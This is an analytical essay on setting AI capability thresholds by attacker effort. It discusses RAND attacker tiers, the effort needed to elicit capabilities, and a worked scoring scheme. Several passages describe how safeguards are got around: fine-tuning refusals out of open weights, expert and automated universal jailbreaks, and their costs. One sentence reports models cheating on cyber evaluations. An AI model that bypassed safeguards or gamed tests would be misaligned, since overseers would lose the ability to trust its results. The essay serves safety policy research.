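A policy would be easier to check if it named an attacker tier (a class of attacker defined by skill, money, staff and time) instead of referring to "well-resourced" actors. The best-known tiers are the five classes of operational capacity that the research organisation RAND described in a 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget up to |
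|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional who sees an opportunity | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber institution | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the best such institutions | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Developers already use these classes to decide how well to protect a model. Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to have an OC3 attacker's ability to steal it. For models that help with new weapons, Anthropic recommends protection at roughly RAND's fourth security level, which corresponds to OC4.

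Threshold drift can also bring a capability within the budget of a weaker class of attacker. In the invented example at the start, obtaining the capability costs $1 million today and the cost halves every six months, so it would fall to the $10,000 budget of an OC2 attacker after 6.6 halvings, or 40 months. Under a policy that considers only lone professionals, the model would therefore raise no concern for more than three years.

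RAND's classes are fixed combinations of skill, staff and money. Magic's undergraduate, with the budget of OC3 but the staff of OC2, fits none of them. Zhang's taxonomy separates these into six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table shows each attribute's lowest and highest tiers and the closest factor in the smart-card scheme.

| Zhang's attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Smart-card factor |
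|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can prompt an existing model | Makes breakthroughs with AI | Expertise |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Mastery of the field | Expertise |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | None |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources | Large permanent facilities | Equipment |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Equipment, through its price |
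| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | Time |

Zhang divides expertise in two because someone may know how to fine-tune a model but know nothing about viruses, or the reverse. Smart-card evaluators handle this with a "multiple expert" level. The taxonomy has no equivalent of the smart-card factors for inside knowledge of the product and special test samples. An AI version would need a factor for access to the weights.

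The larger difference is that Zhang describes what an attacker has, while certification schemes score what an attack needs. A threshold has to connect the two. One way is to say that an attacker with resources a₁ to a₆ can carry out an attack that needs n₁ to n₆ if

nᵢ ≤ aᵢ for every attribute i

Keeping the six attributes separate avoids adding unlike things, so money can't offset missing knowledge in this scheme. In practice, though, an attacker with money can often hire an expert or rent a laboratory. The smart-card method of adding points allows for such trade-offs, but only at the rates in its table. The six attributes also allow 12,500 combinations, so a regulator would have to choose a few profiles and publish them. Zhang suggests that developers specify their profiles before testing, as medical researchers do with their plans for analysing a trial. That would stop a company from deciding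 afterwards that the attacker who succeeded was unrealistically skilled.

### Can evaluators match a state?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test rules out misuse only if the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Testers can probably outperform amateurs, but they may not match a state, which can assign large teams and specialised experts to the task. They also can't find out how far behind they are, because a state's best methods are classified.

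Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that a state may have little reason to try if a model is no better than the state's own experts, since using the experts is simpler. The incentive grows once a model exceeds human ability or makes dangerous work cheap enough to do on a huge scale. AI models have since begun to do this in some fields, as the attack on HAWK suggests, so their objection is stronger now than when they published it.

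They also offer part of a reply, which is that testers can have advantages attackers lack, such as a model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. These advantages last only while the weights stay secret. A state that steals the weights can do everything the testers did and add its own methods.

A threshold pegged to attacker effort works better for most purposes, because testers don't have to match every attacker. If the limit is $25,000, they have to find out what a small group could do with that sum, and a company can spend many times as much on finding out. The model doesn't cross this threshold just because a state could get the same result with $100 million. For a threshold that covers states, the developer should not rely on a test that fails to elicit the capability. It can assume that a state with the weights would succeed, and concentrate on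 preventing theft and restricting access.

A weakness of this reply is that a state's elicitation method could leak. A small group might then be able to use it for a few thousand dollars, which would immediately make the testers' estimate wrong.

Automation may narrow the gap between developers and well-resourced attackers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met a goal of building an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic hopes such a system could help it stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). Those hundreds of participants are a weaker benchmark than an intelligence agency, and the system tests safeguards instead of capability. But a developer can use its newest model for this work before anyone else has it,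 an advantage that a chip laboratory never had.

In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes, which are well below the top class of attackers, to develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime", as Zhang reports. In the same month, it concluded that the model had not crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research, but said that this too was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

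Anthropic's policy at the time had a good rule for such cases. The company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Under the current version, Anthropic discusses whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and argues its case. With an effort score, testers would still be uncertain, but they could give a more informative answer than "we cannot rule it out". For example, they might be confident that a team with $100,000 would fail but unsure about one with $5 million, and safeguards could differ accordingly.

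### A limit on how well models predict text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text and involves no attacker.

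A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually followed the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity on that text is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity, and any model below it would need further safeguards.

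Perplexity has advantages over an effort score. A tester can compute it quickly from a fixed set of texts, without hiring skilled attackers or judging who counts as an expert. Two laboratories using the same model and texts should get the same number. Perplexity also changes gradually as models improve, which could give developers an early warning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but had serious objections. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. This can make it much better at long tasks, such as breaking into a network, without making it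 better at predicting text.

A developer could game a perplexity score by mixing its model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The probability of each right token would fall by about half, so the perplexity would roughly double, for example from 8 to 16. But the model would be as capable as before, and anyone could recover the original by removing the random half. Inspectors could forbid this trick, but they would then have to examine how each company built its model as well as the score.

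Threshold drift is a further problem. New tools and fine-tuning let attackers do more with a model, but its perplexity on a fixed text stays the same for as long as the model does, because perplexity leaves out elicitation altogether. It also doesn't reflect the developer's safeguards or how the developer tests them, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model depends on both.

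Developers could still use perplexity and attacker effort together. Frontier Model Forum suggests using training compute as a first signal of which models need attention, and then comparing those models with one whose abilities are already known. Developers could similarly use perplexity to choose which models to put through an expensive test of attacker effort. Low perplexity would be a reason to run the test, but because of the reinforcement learning that Kaplan describes, high perplexity would not be a reason to skip it.

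## How much effort it takes to draw out a model's capabilities

Few company policies specify how much time or money testers should spend on elicitation, but researchers have begun to measure what that effort achieves. In the most useful experiments, they keep the model the same and change only the tools, the computing budget or the fine-tuning, so any large change in the success rate comes from elicitation.

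Davidson and colleagues made an early comparison in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed published techniques, such as better prompting, web browsing and choosing the best of several answers, and estimated how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement from each. For most techniques it was more than five times as much, and for some more than 20 times. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review involved no new experiments, and the models it covers are now several generations old.

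### Better software around the same model

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model on cybersecurity tasks, according to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The staff changed the instructions, the command-line tool and the way the system handled long tasks. With up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

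That saving halves the running cost almost three times. Smart-card evaluators would score the two weeks of development under identification and the cheaper attempts under exploitation. Suppose the two weeks cost $20,000 and each attempt with the old scaffold cost $10. The new scaffold saves $8.70 per attempt, so it pays for itself after about 2,300 attempts. An attacker with one target would have little reason to build it, but anyone who can download a finished scaffold gets the saving immediately.

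The gain may be somewhat overstated. AISI measured the improvement on what it calls its development set, but also says it did the two weeks of work on a separate development set. If the two sets overlap, the staff may have tuned the scaffold to the same tasks they used to measure the gain.

Scaffolds may also add less to newer models. On a software engineering benchmark, AISI compared the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest combination of model and scaffold that outsiders had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised average success by almost 40%, and has since narrowed. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or developers had not yet adapted their scaffolds to the latest models.

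### Larger computing budgets

Raising the token limit is the simplest way to spend more on elicitation, because it takes money but almost no skill. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports tests with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks remained unsolved at 10 million tokens but were within reach at 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points:

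success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each further gain of b points therefore takes twice as much effort as the one before. The value of b also depends on the model, and models from November 2025 gained more from large budgets than older ones did.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in other fields, using the same basic scaffold throughout. The table shows how much the average score rose when they raised the token budget above the highest that evaluators typically use.

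| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

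The software gains are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets for those tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026) found that starting from 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase raised software performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, even 625 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The cyber results were the most worrying for anyone who wants to set a limit, because all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

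These results also depend on whether a model can find out that it has made a mistake. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each one was right, but only nine when they did not. A hacker usually learns at once whether an exploit has worked, while someone following instructions for a biological experiment may wait weeks to find out. The same token budget would therefore probably help the second person less.

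Evaluators often summarise such results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI calculated 80% time horizons for cyber tasks at two budgets.

| Model | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| The strongest models | 2 hours | 14 hours |

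The 14-hour figure is very rough, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. In the first row, a budget 20 times as large made the horizon six times as long. A curve through those two points is

H = H₀ × (b ÷ b₀)^0.6

where H is the horizon with a budget of b tokens and H₀ is the horizon with b₀. On this curve, doubling the length of task takes about three times as many tokens. AISI also fitted a curve to the cheapest successful attempt at each task, which suggests a factor of two or less. Both estimates average over tasks that vary a great deal.

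If a developer set a threshold at tasks that take an expert eight hours, the strongest models would appear to be far below it with a budget of 2.5 million tokens but would exceed it with 50 million. In the March study, an attempt at the larger budget cost about $10 on average.

### What a completed cyber task costs

The most expensive of AISI's own attempts in that study cost less than $60. In Irregular's tests, the average attempt cost under $1 for easy challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, although a few approached $100. These are prices per attempt, including failures. To estimate what an attacker would pay for a result, AISI and Irregular use cost per success:

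cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c ÷ p. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If tokens cost $0.20 per million and each attempt used its whole budget, a success would cost $8 on average with the small budget and $33 with the large one, so the attacker would spend less by making many short attempts.

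An average over many tasks can hide the difficult ones. A 5% success rate might mean that the model always solves one easy task in 20 and never solves the other 19. Repeating short attempts would then never solve those 19, so their cost per success at that small budget would be infinite. A threshold should therefore use the cost per success on a particular task. For their difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular found that this cost fell as the budget grew, then rose again because the extra tokens went into attempts that had already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is a reasonable estimate of what a well-informed attacker would pay.

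The 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Anterola and colleagues discuss is a more realistic example. It would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. At the March study's average token price, ten attempts using all 100 million tokens each would cost about $200, or $33 for each of Mythos Preview's six successes. Even at ten times that price, each success would cost about $330, compared with $2,000 for an expert paid $100 an hour.

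An attack on a real company would take more effort, because the simulated network had no defenders and the attacker started with access to it. A real attacker would have to get in first, and each failed attempt might alert somebody. Some test successes may also be false, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If evaluators count a cheated task as a success, they will underestimate the effort required.

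The calculation can also overestimate the cost, because an attacker doesn't need a model that can carry out the whole attack alone. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that models already matter when they speed up steps that used to require a specialist, such as developing an exploit, while a person directs the rest. Small companies have been fairly safe because skilled attackers had better targets, and cheaper attacks would make them less safe. The argument is plausible, but Irregular gives no figures for how far the cost of a real attack has fallen.

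The testers already know the solutions to all these tasks. Inventing a new attack can cost far more. The HAWK result, for example, took $100,000 of model use.

### Fine-tuning by a well-funded attacker

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone can fine-tune such a model, so refusals offer little protection. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

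The OpenAI team assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and who could collect specialist data. The attacker could spend perhaps seven figures in dollars on GPU time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. In RAND's classification, a budget of several million dollars would fall under OC4, the category for standard operations by leading cyber institutions. The team also used OpenAI's own training methods, which were probably better than those of most attackers.

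The team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. The team then trained a biology version with web browsing and specialist data, and a cybersecurity version on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. The results differed greatly between the two fields.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of fine-tuning | Large gains on many tests | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
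| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | Worse on all but one internal test, similar on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
| OpenAI's High threshold | Not reached | Not reached |

In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI used o3 as a reference point because it had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

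This is the closest any developer has come to testing a threshold pegged to attacker effort. The attacker had a stated level of skill and an approximate budget, and the team compared the result with a stated level of danger. But the experiment tested only one kind of attacker. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool, changes that may cost far less than a million dollars. They plot a biology score against training steps but don't convert the steps into money, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker with $50,000 could have achieved.

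Letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, or training it on a stronger model's successful attempts, raised its cybersecurity score by no more than four percentage points. By extrapolation, the model would have needed 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but one attacking a live system would probably be noticed.

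The team listed several reasons it might have underestimated the danger. Its training data was limited and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. It used simple scaffolds, and it did not train the model further on the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can now try better scaffolds, so the model could have crossed the threshold since August 2025.

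Removing dangerous material from the training data might make fine-tuning take more effort, because the attacker would have to find the material and teach it to the model. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but this had no clear effect on its biology scores. In October 2026, AISI found that such filtering was effective in open models that work with proteins, but that fine-tuning could sometimes undo it.

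### Expert hours against safeguards

AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system and more than seven hours in the other, about 40 times as long. These times measure the strength of the safeguards, not how dangerous the model would be without them.

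Two systems are too few to support the UK government's description of this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. In the same report, AISI found that simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, and that safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Resistance depended on how much work the company had put into its safeguards.

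The two times also measure different kinds of work. In the ten-minute test, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while in the seven-hour test, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. Smart-card evaluators would score developing the jailbreak under identification, whereas the work in the ten-minute test is closer to exploitation. If someone published the newer jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the company fixed the weakness.

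Chance also matters because AISI gives a single time for each system. If an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of searching, an observed ratio of 42 would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a true ratio of average search times anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. Real search times may vary less than this, but AISI would need several experts working separately on each system to find out.

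The result also depends on who the experts are, what tools they have and when they stop. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its own staff. A specialist who has just broken a similar system might be faster. The experts stopped when they had a jailbreak that made the model comply with a high proportion of harmful requests. Meeting a stricter standard, such as getting answers a novice could use, might take longer. If an expert gives up after five hours, the tester can record only that a jailbreak would take that person more than five hours.

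Better tools could make expert hours a poor measure of effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool is running, an attacker needs little expert time and instead pays for computing and for replacing any accounts the company blocks. A useful score would therefore include the hours needed with and without automation, and the number of requests sent to the model.

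In a more recent test, in spring 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, as The Decoder reported. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so the six hours apply to an earlier version, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final one. The figure is also not directly comparable with the seven hours for biology, though it suggests that strong safeguards are no longer confined to that field.

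Attackers need much less time with models whose weights are published, because they can switch off any separate monitoring and train away refusals. AISI reported in July 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. Strong safeguards on a closed model may therefore keep a capability from attackers for only about half a year before they can get it from an open model.

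### How quickly new models reduce the effort

The best-known measurements of AI progress compare each new model with earlier ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports for METR that time horizons on its mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table compares this with earlier estimates.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
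|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 6 times |
| METR, January 2026, old task set | Software | 109 days | 10 times |
| METR, January 2026, new task set | Software | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Mainly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The two January figures cover the same period since 2024. METR (2026) obtained the shorter one after changing the tasks, which lowered its estimates for some older models and raised them for some newer ones. The November figure is longer than 89 days, but it comes from different tasks and models, so it doesn't show that progress slowed.

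AISI deliberately kept elicitation the same, with a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task, so its trend mostly reflects better models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the 4.7-month trend. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure its limit.

Even this trend depends on elicitation, because newer models make better use of large token budgets. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one.

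A longer horizon also makes a task of a given length cheaper. If doubling the horizon of one model takes three times as many tokens, a new model with twice the horizon can do the old model's hardest tasks with about a third of the tokens. If horizons double every 4.7 months and the price per token stays constant, the cost of a given cyber task would halve about every three months. With METR's figure of 3.6 months, it would halve in just over two. This is a rough calculation from a few measurements, and it applies only if attackers can switch to each new model.

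These trends should not be used to predict how fast an old model becomes dangerous, because they come mostly from replacing one model with another. The halving time in the earlier formula for an effort-pegged threshold concerns a single unchanged model. An attacker who can use a newer model may have no reason to draw more out of the old one. The old model matters most when it has weaker safeguards or when its weights are public.

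Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The task lengths are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed several assumptions about how long people take, which moved the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would affect a rule based on the rate of progress less than a threshold fixed at eight hours.

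The trend may not apply to tasks without clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer therefore can't assume that the effort needed to plan a biological attack is falling as fast as the effort needed to find a software flaw.

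### Which parts of the effort are still guesses

Researchers have measured computing costs in most detail, and have much less evidence about skill, knowledge and equipment.

| Component of effort | Evidence so far | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Money for run-time computing | Success rates at several budgets, and dollars per attempt | Halves in roughly two to three months with new models; unknown for an unchanged model |
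| Time to build a scaffold | One two-week project | Unknown |
| Money for fine-tuning | One test, with an assumed budget in the millions | Unknown |
| Expert time to get past safeguards | Single times for a few systems | Has risen for some systems, but one automated method already exists |
| Access to model weights | Open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks | The gap has narrowed since 2025 |
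| Expertise in elicitation | No comparison of testers with different skills | Unknown |
| Knowledge and laboratory equipment | Tests of particular steps | Unknown |

Some evidence suggests that models reduce the expertise needed to carry out a task. In a study described by AISI, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who used only the internet. But the study measured how much unmodified models help, not how much skill an attacker needs to draw out more capability.

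The most important missing figure is how quickly elicitation becomes cheaper for an unchanged model. AISI's two-week project gives one large saving, but we can't tell from a single improvement how often others will follow. Researchers could measure the rate by giving a new team the same budget every six months to get as much as possible out of the same public-weights model. Each team would use the latest methods, and the researchers would have to record changes in computing prices. The gpt-oss model would be a good choice, since OpenAI has published results for August 2025 and nobody can alter the copies in circulation.

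## A worked effort score for an AI threshold

Nobody appears to have proposed an attack-potential score for AI capability thresholds. The closest proposals score attacks on AI systems or the effort needed to get past their safeguards.

The most direct borrowing is ISO/IEC 25959, a planned international standard with an attack-potential table for deep learning. In this standard, an attack makes a model fail, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign so that a car reads it as a speed limit. BSI's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal, explains that laboratories need the table to decide which papers to read. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. With a suitable table, a laboratory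 could skip attacks that take more effort than the product must resist.

Eight national standards bodies supported the project, according to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a talk announcement from the annual Common Criteria conference. The editors are also looking at threats to language models and AI agents. ISO still lists the standard as under development. The standard's table would be used to score how hard it is to attack a model, whereas a capability threshold concerns how hard it is to use a model to attack something else.

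In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards. They did this by combining 67 mostly public techniques at random. In July 2026, the cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower limit for those models. Their list of techniques is part of a numbered version of a minimum standard, much like the toolkits for burglary tests.

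*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) comes closer to a capability threshold. It sets out how a developer could argue that a model is unable to give dangerous help with cyberattacks, and it defines the attackers. One type of attacker is a non-expert with some technical skill, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks. This definition limits skill, money and time but doesn't assign points to them, so it can't be used to compare an attack that takes more money with one that takes more time.

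### What other fields had to change

The car industry's example table doesn't score identification and exploitation separately, so publishing an attack can change the attack's score a lot. Breier and Hou propose normally scoring an attack as if the attacker were repeating a known method, and giving a part no credit for resistance until there is evidence for it.

The factors in the car table also affect each other. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes an attack that works without confidential design data. The attack scores eight points, 13 fewer than the version that needs the data. Confidential knowledge accounts for only seven points in the table, so the other six points of the difference must come from the remaining factors. An AI score would probably behave the same way, because an elicitation method that needs no private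 data is likely to take less time and skill too.

PSA Certified, a scheme for chips in connected devices, kept the smart-card points but dropped the factor for special samples. The scheme normally assumes that attackers can get chips before the manufacturer locks them. PSA Certified's *Attack Methods* (2024) gives two scores for an attack that disturbs a chip during startup. If the attack reveals a key that all the devices share, it scores 11 points for identification and two for exploitation. If the attacker has to repeat the disturbance on every device, exploitation scores nine. A shared elicitation method is more like the shared key, because one person can work it out and post it online.

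For larger equipment such as payment terminals, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) uses different point values than for smart cards. An expert counts for two points in identification instead of five. Evaluators also divide unattended machine time by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person only eight. An AI score needs a similar rule for agents that run overnight.

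Software attacks are harder to score. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, writes that evaluators use the smart-card table for purposes it was never meant for, because few other methods are widely accepted. The table counts the chips an attacker needs, which is irrelevant to most remote attacks, and it barely considers attacks with several parts. His example is an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that used four flaws, each worth six to eight identification points. Adding them would give 24 to 32 points. But one expert with one computer could find all four, and the Joint Interpretation Library's rule for larger equipment is to rate the whole attack once. In the smart-card table, that would give about 11 points: five for more than a month of work, five for expertise and one for equipment.

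The ISO/IEC 25959 proposal, which covers face recognition among other uses, would redefine the factors in terms that AI researchers use, such as whether the attacker can see inside the model, how much GPU time the attack takes and how many queries it needs. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), which rates attacks on AI assistants, similarly grades equipment from a laptop to a cluster of GPUs.

### Choosing the factors and the limit

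The score below is an invented illustration. Its points and limit are untested, and its figures do not describe any real model.

The capability is completing a specified attack on a simulated company network from start to finish. Testers use a copy of the model that rarely refuses. Identification means finding an elicitation method and writing instructions for it. Exploitation means another person following those instructions against a different network. A low score means the capability is easy to obtain, so a model crosses the threshold when its score is at or below the limit.

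| Factor and level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Time: under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Time: under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Time: under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Time: over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Expertise: layman | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise: proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise: expert | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise: experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Model access: ordinary account or public weights | 0 | 0 |
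| Model access: the developer's fine-tuning service | 2 | 2 |
| Model access: secret weights | 9 | 9 |
| Computing and money: under $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing and money: $1,000 to $10,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Computing and money: $10,000 to $200,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Computing and money: over $200,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Task data: none or public | 0 | 0 |
| Task data: written or bought for the purpose | 2 | 2 |
| Task data: confidential | 4 | 3 |

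Most of the points come from the smart-card table, with money in place of equipment and task data in place of knowledge. The points for model access are new, and they apply in both phases because everyone who repeats the method needs access too. Wages don't count as money, since time and expertise already cover them. Refusals and account checks add no points because the score measures capability, not safeguards.

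The limit comes from a description of the attacker. Suppose the threshold concerns a small criminal group with ordinary accounts and public data. To find a method, it has one expert, up to a month and $25,000. For each further target, it has a proficient member, up to a week and $5,000. In the order of the table, the points are

identification: 3 + 5 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 11

exploitation: 4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 8

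The limit is therefore 19. Because the score is a total, an attack can score 19 and still be beyond this group. For example, it could cost $300,000 but take less time and skill. A regulator who wanted to exclude such cases would have to compare each factor separately.

### One model before and after a public tool

When the model comes out, an expert needs two months and $60,000 of computing to obtain the capability. The expert writes agent software, prepares practice tasks and fine-tunes the model through the developer's service. A proficient person following instructions that include the practice tasks needs a few days, $4,000 and the same service.

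Seven months later, somebody publishes a free agent tool that is much better at long attacks. An expert can now adapt the tool in three weeks for $8,000, without fine-tuning or private data. A proficient follower needs a few hours and $840. As with a mature attack on a smart card, the work of inventing the tool no longer adds points to the score.

| Factor | At release | After seven months |
|---|---|---|
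| Identification: time | 5 | 3 |
| Identification: expertise | 5 | 5 |
| Identification: model access | 2 | 0 |
| Identification: computing and money | 3 | 1 |
| Identification: task data | 2 | 0 |
| Identification subtotal | 17 | 9 |
| Exploitation: time | 4 | 3 |
| Exploitation: expertise | 2 | 2 |
| Exploitation: model access | 2 | 0 |
| Exploitation: computing and money | 2 | 0 |
| Exploitation: task data | 0 | 0 |
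| Exploitation subtotal | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 27 | 14 |

At release, the model scores eight points above the limit. The tool lowers its score by 13 points, to five below the limit, without changing the model itself. Better tools can cause large jumps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a case in which techniques including tool use and step-by-step reasoning improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

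### Four ways to update the score

Whether the new tool triggers safeguards depends on the rule for updating the score.

| Update rule | Score it gives | Safeguards triggered | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers keep using the tools from release | 27 | Never | Every later tool |
| A panel revises the tables every three months | 14 | Month 9 | New tools between revisions, and private ones |
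| The result expires after 12 months | 14 | Month 12 | Anything that happens before the date |
| Testers compare the model with an older one | 5 points below the older model | Never | Tools that help both models |

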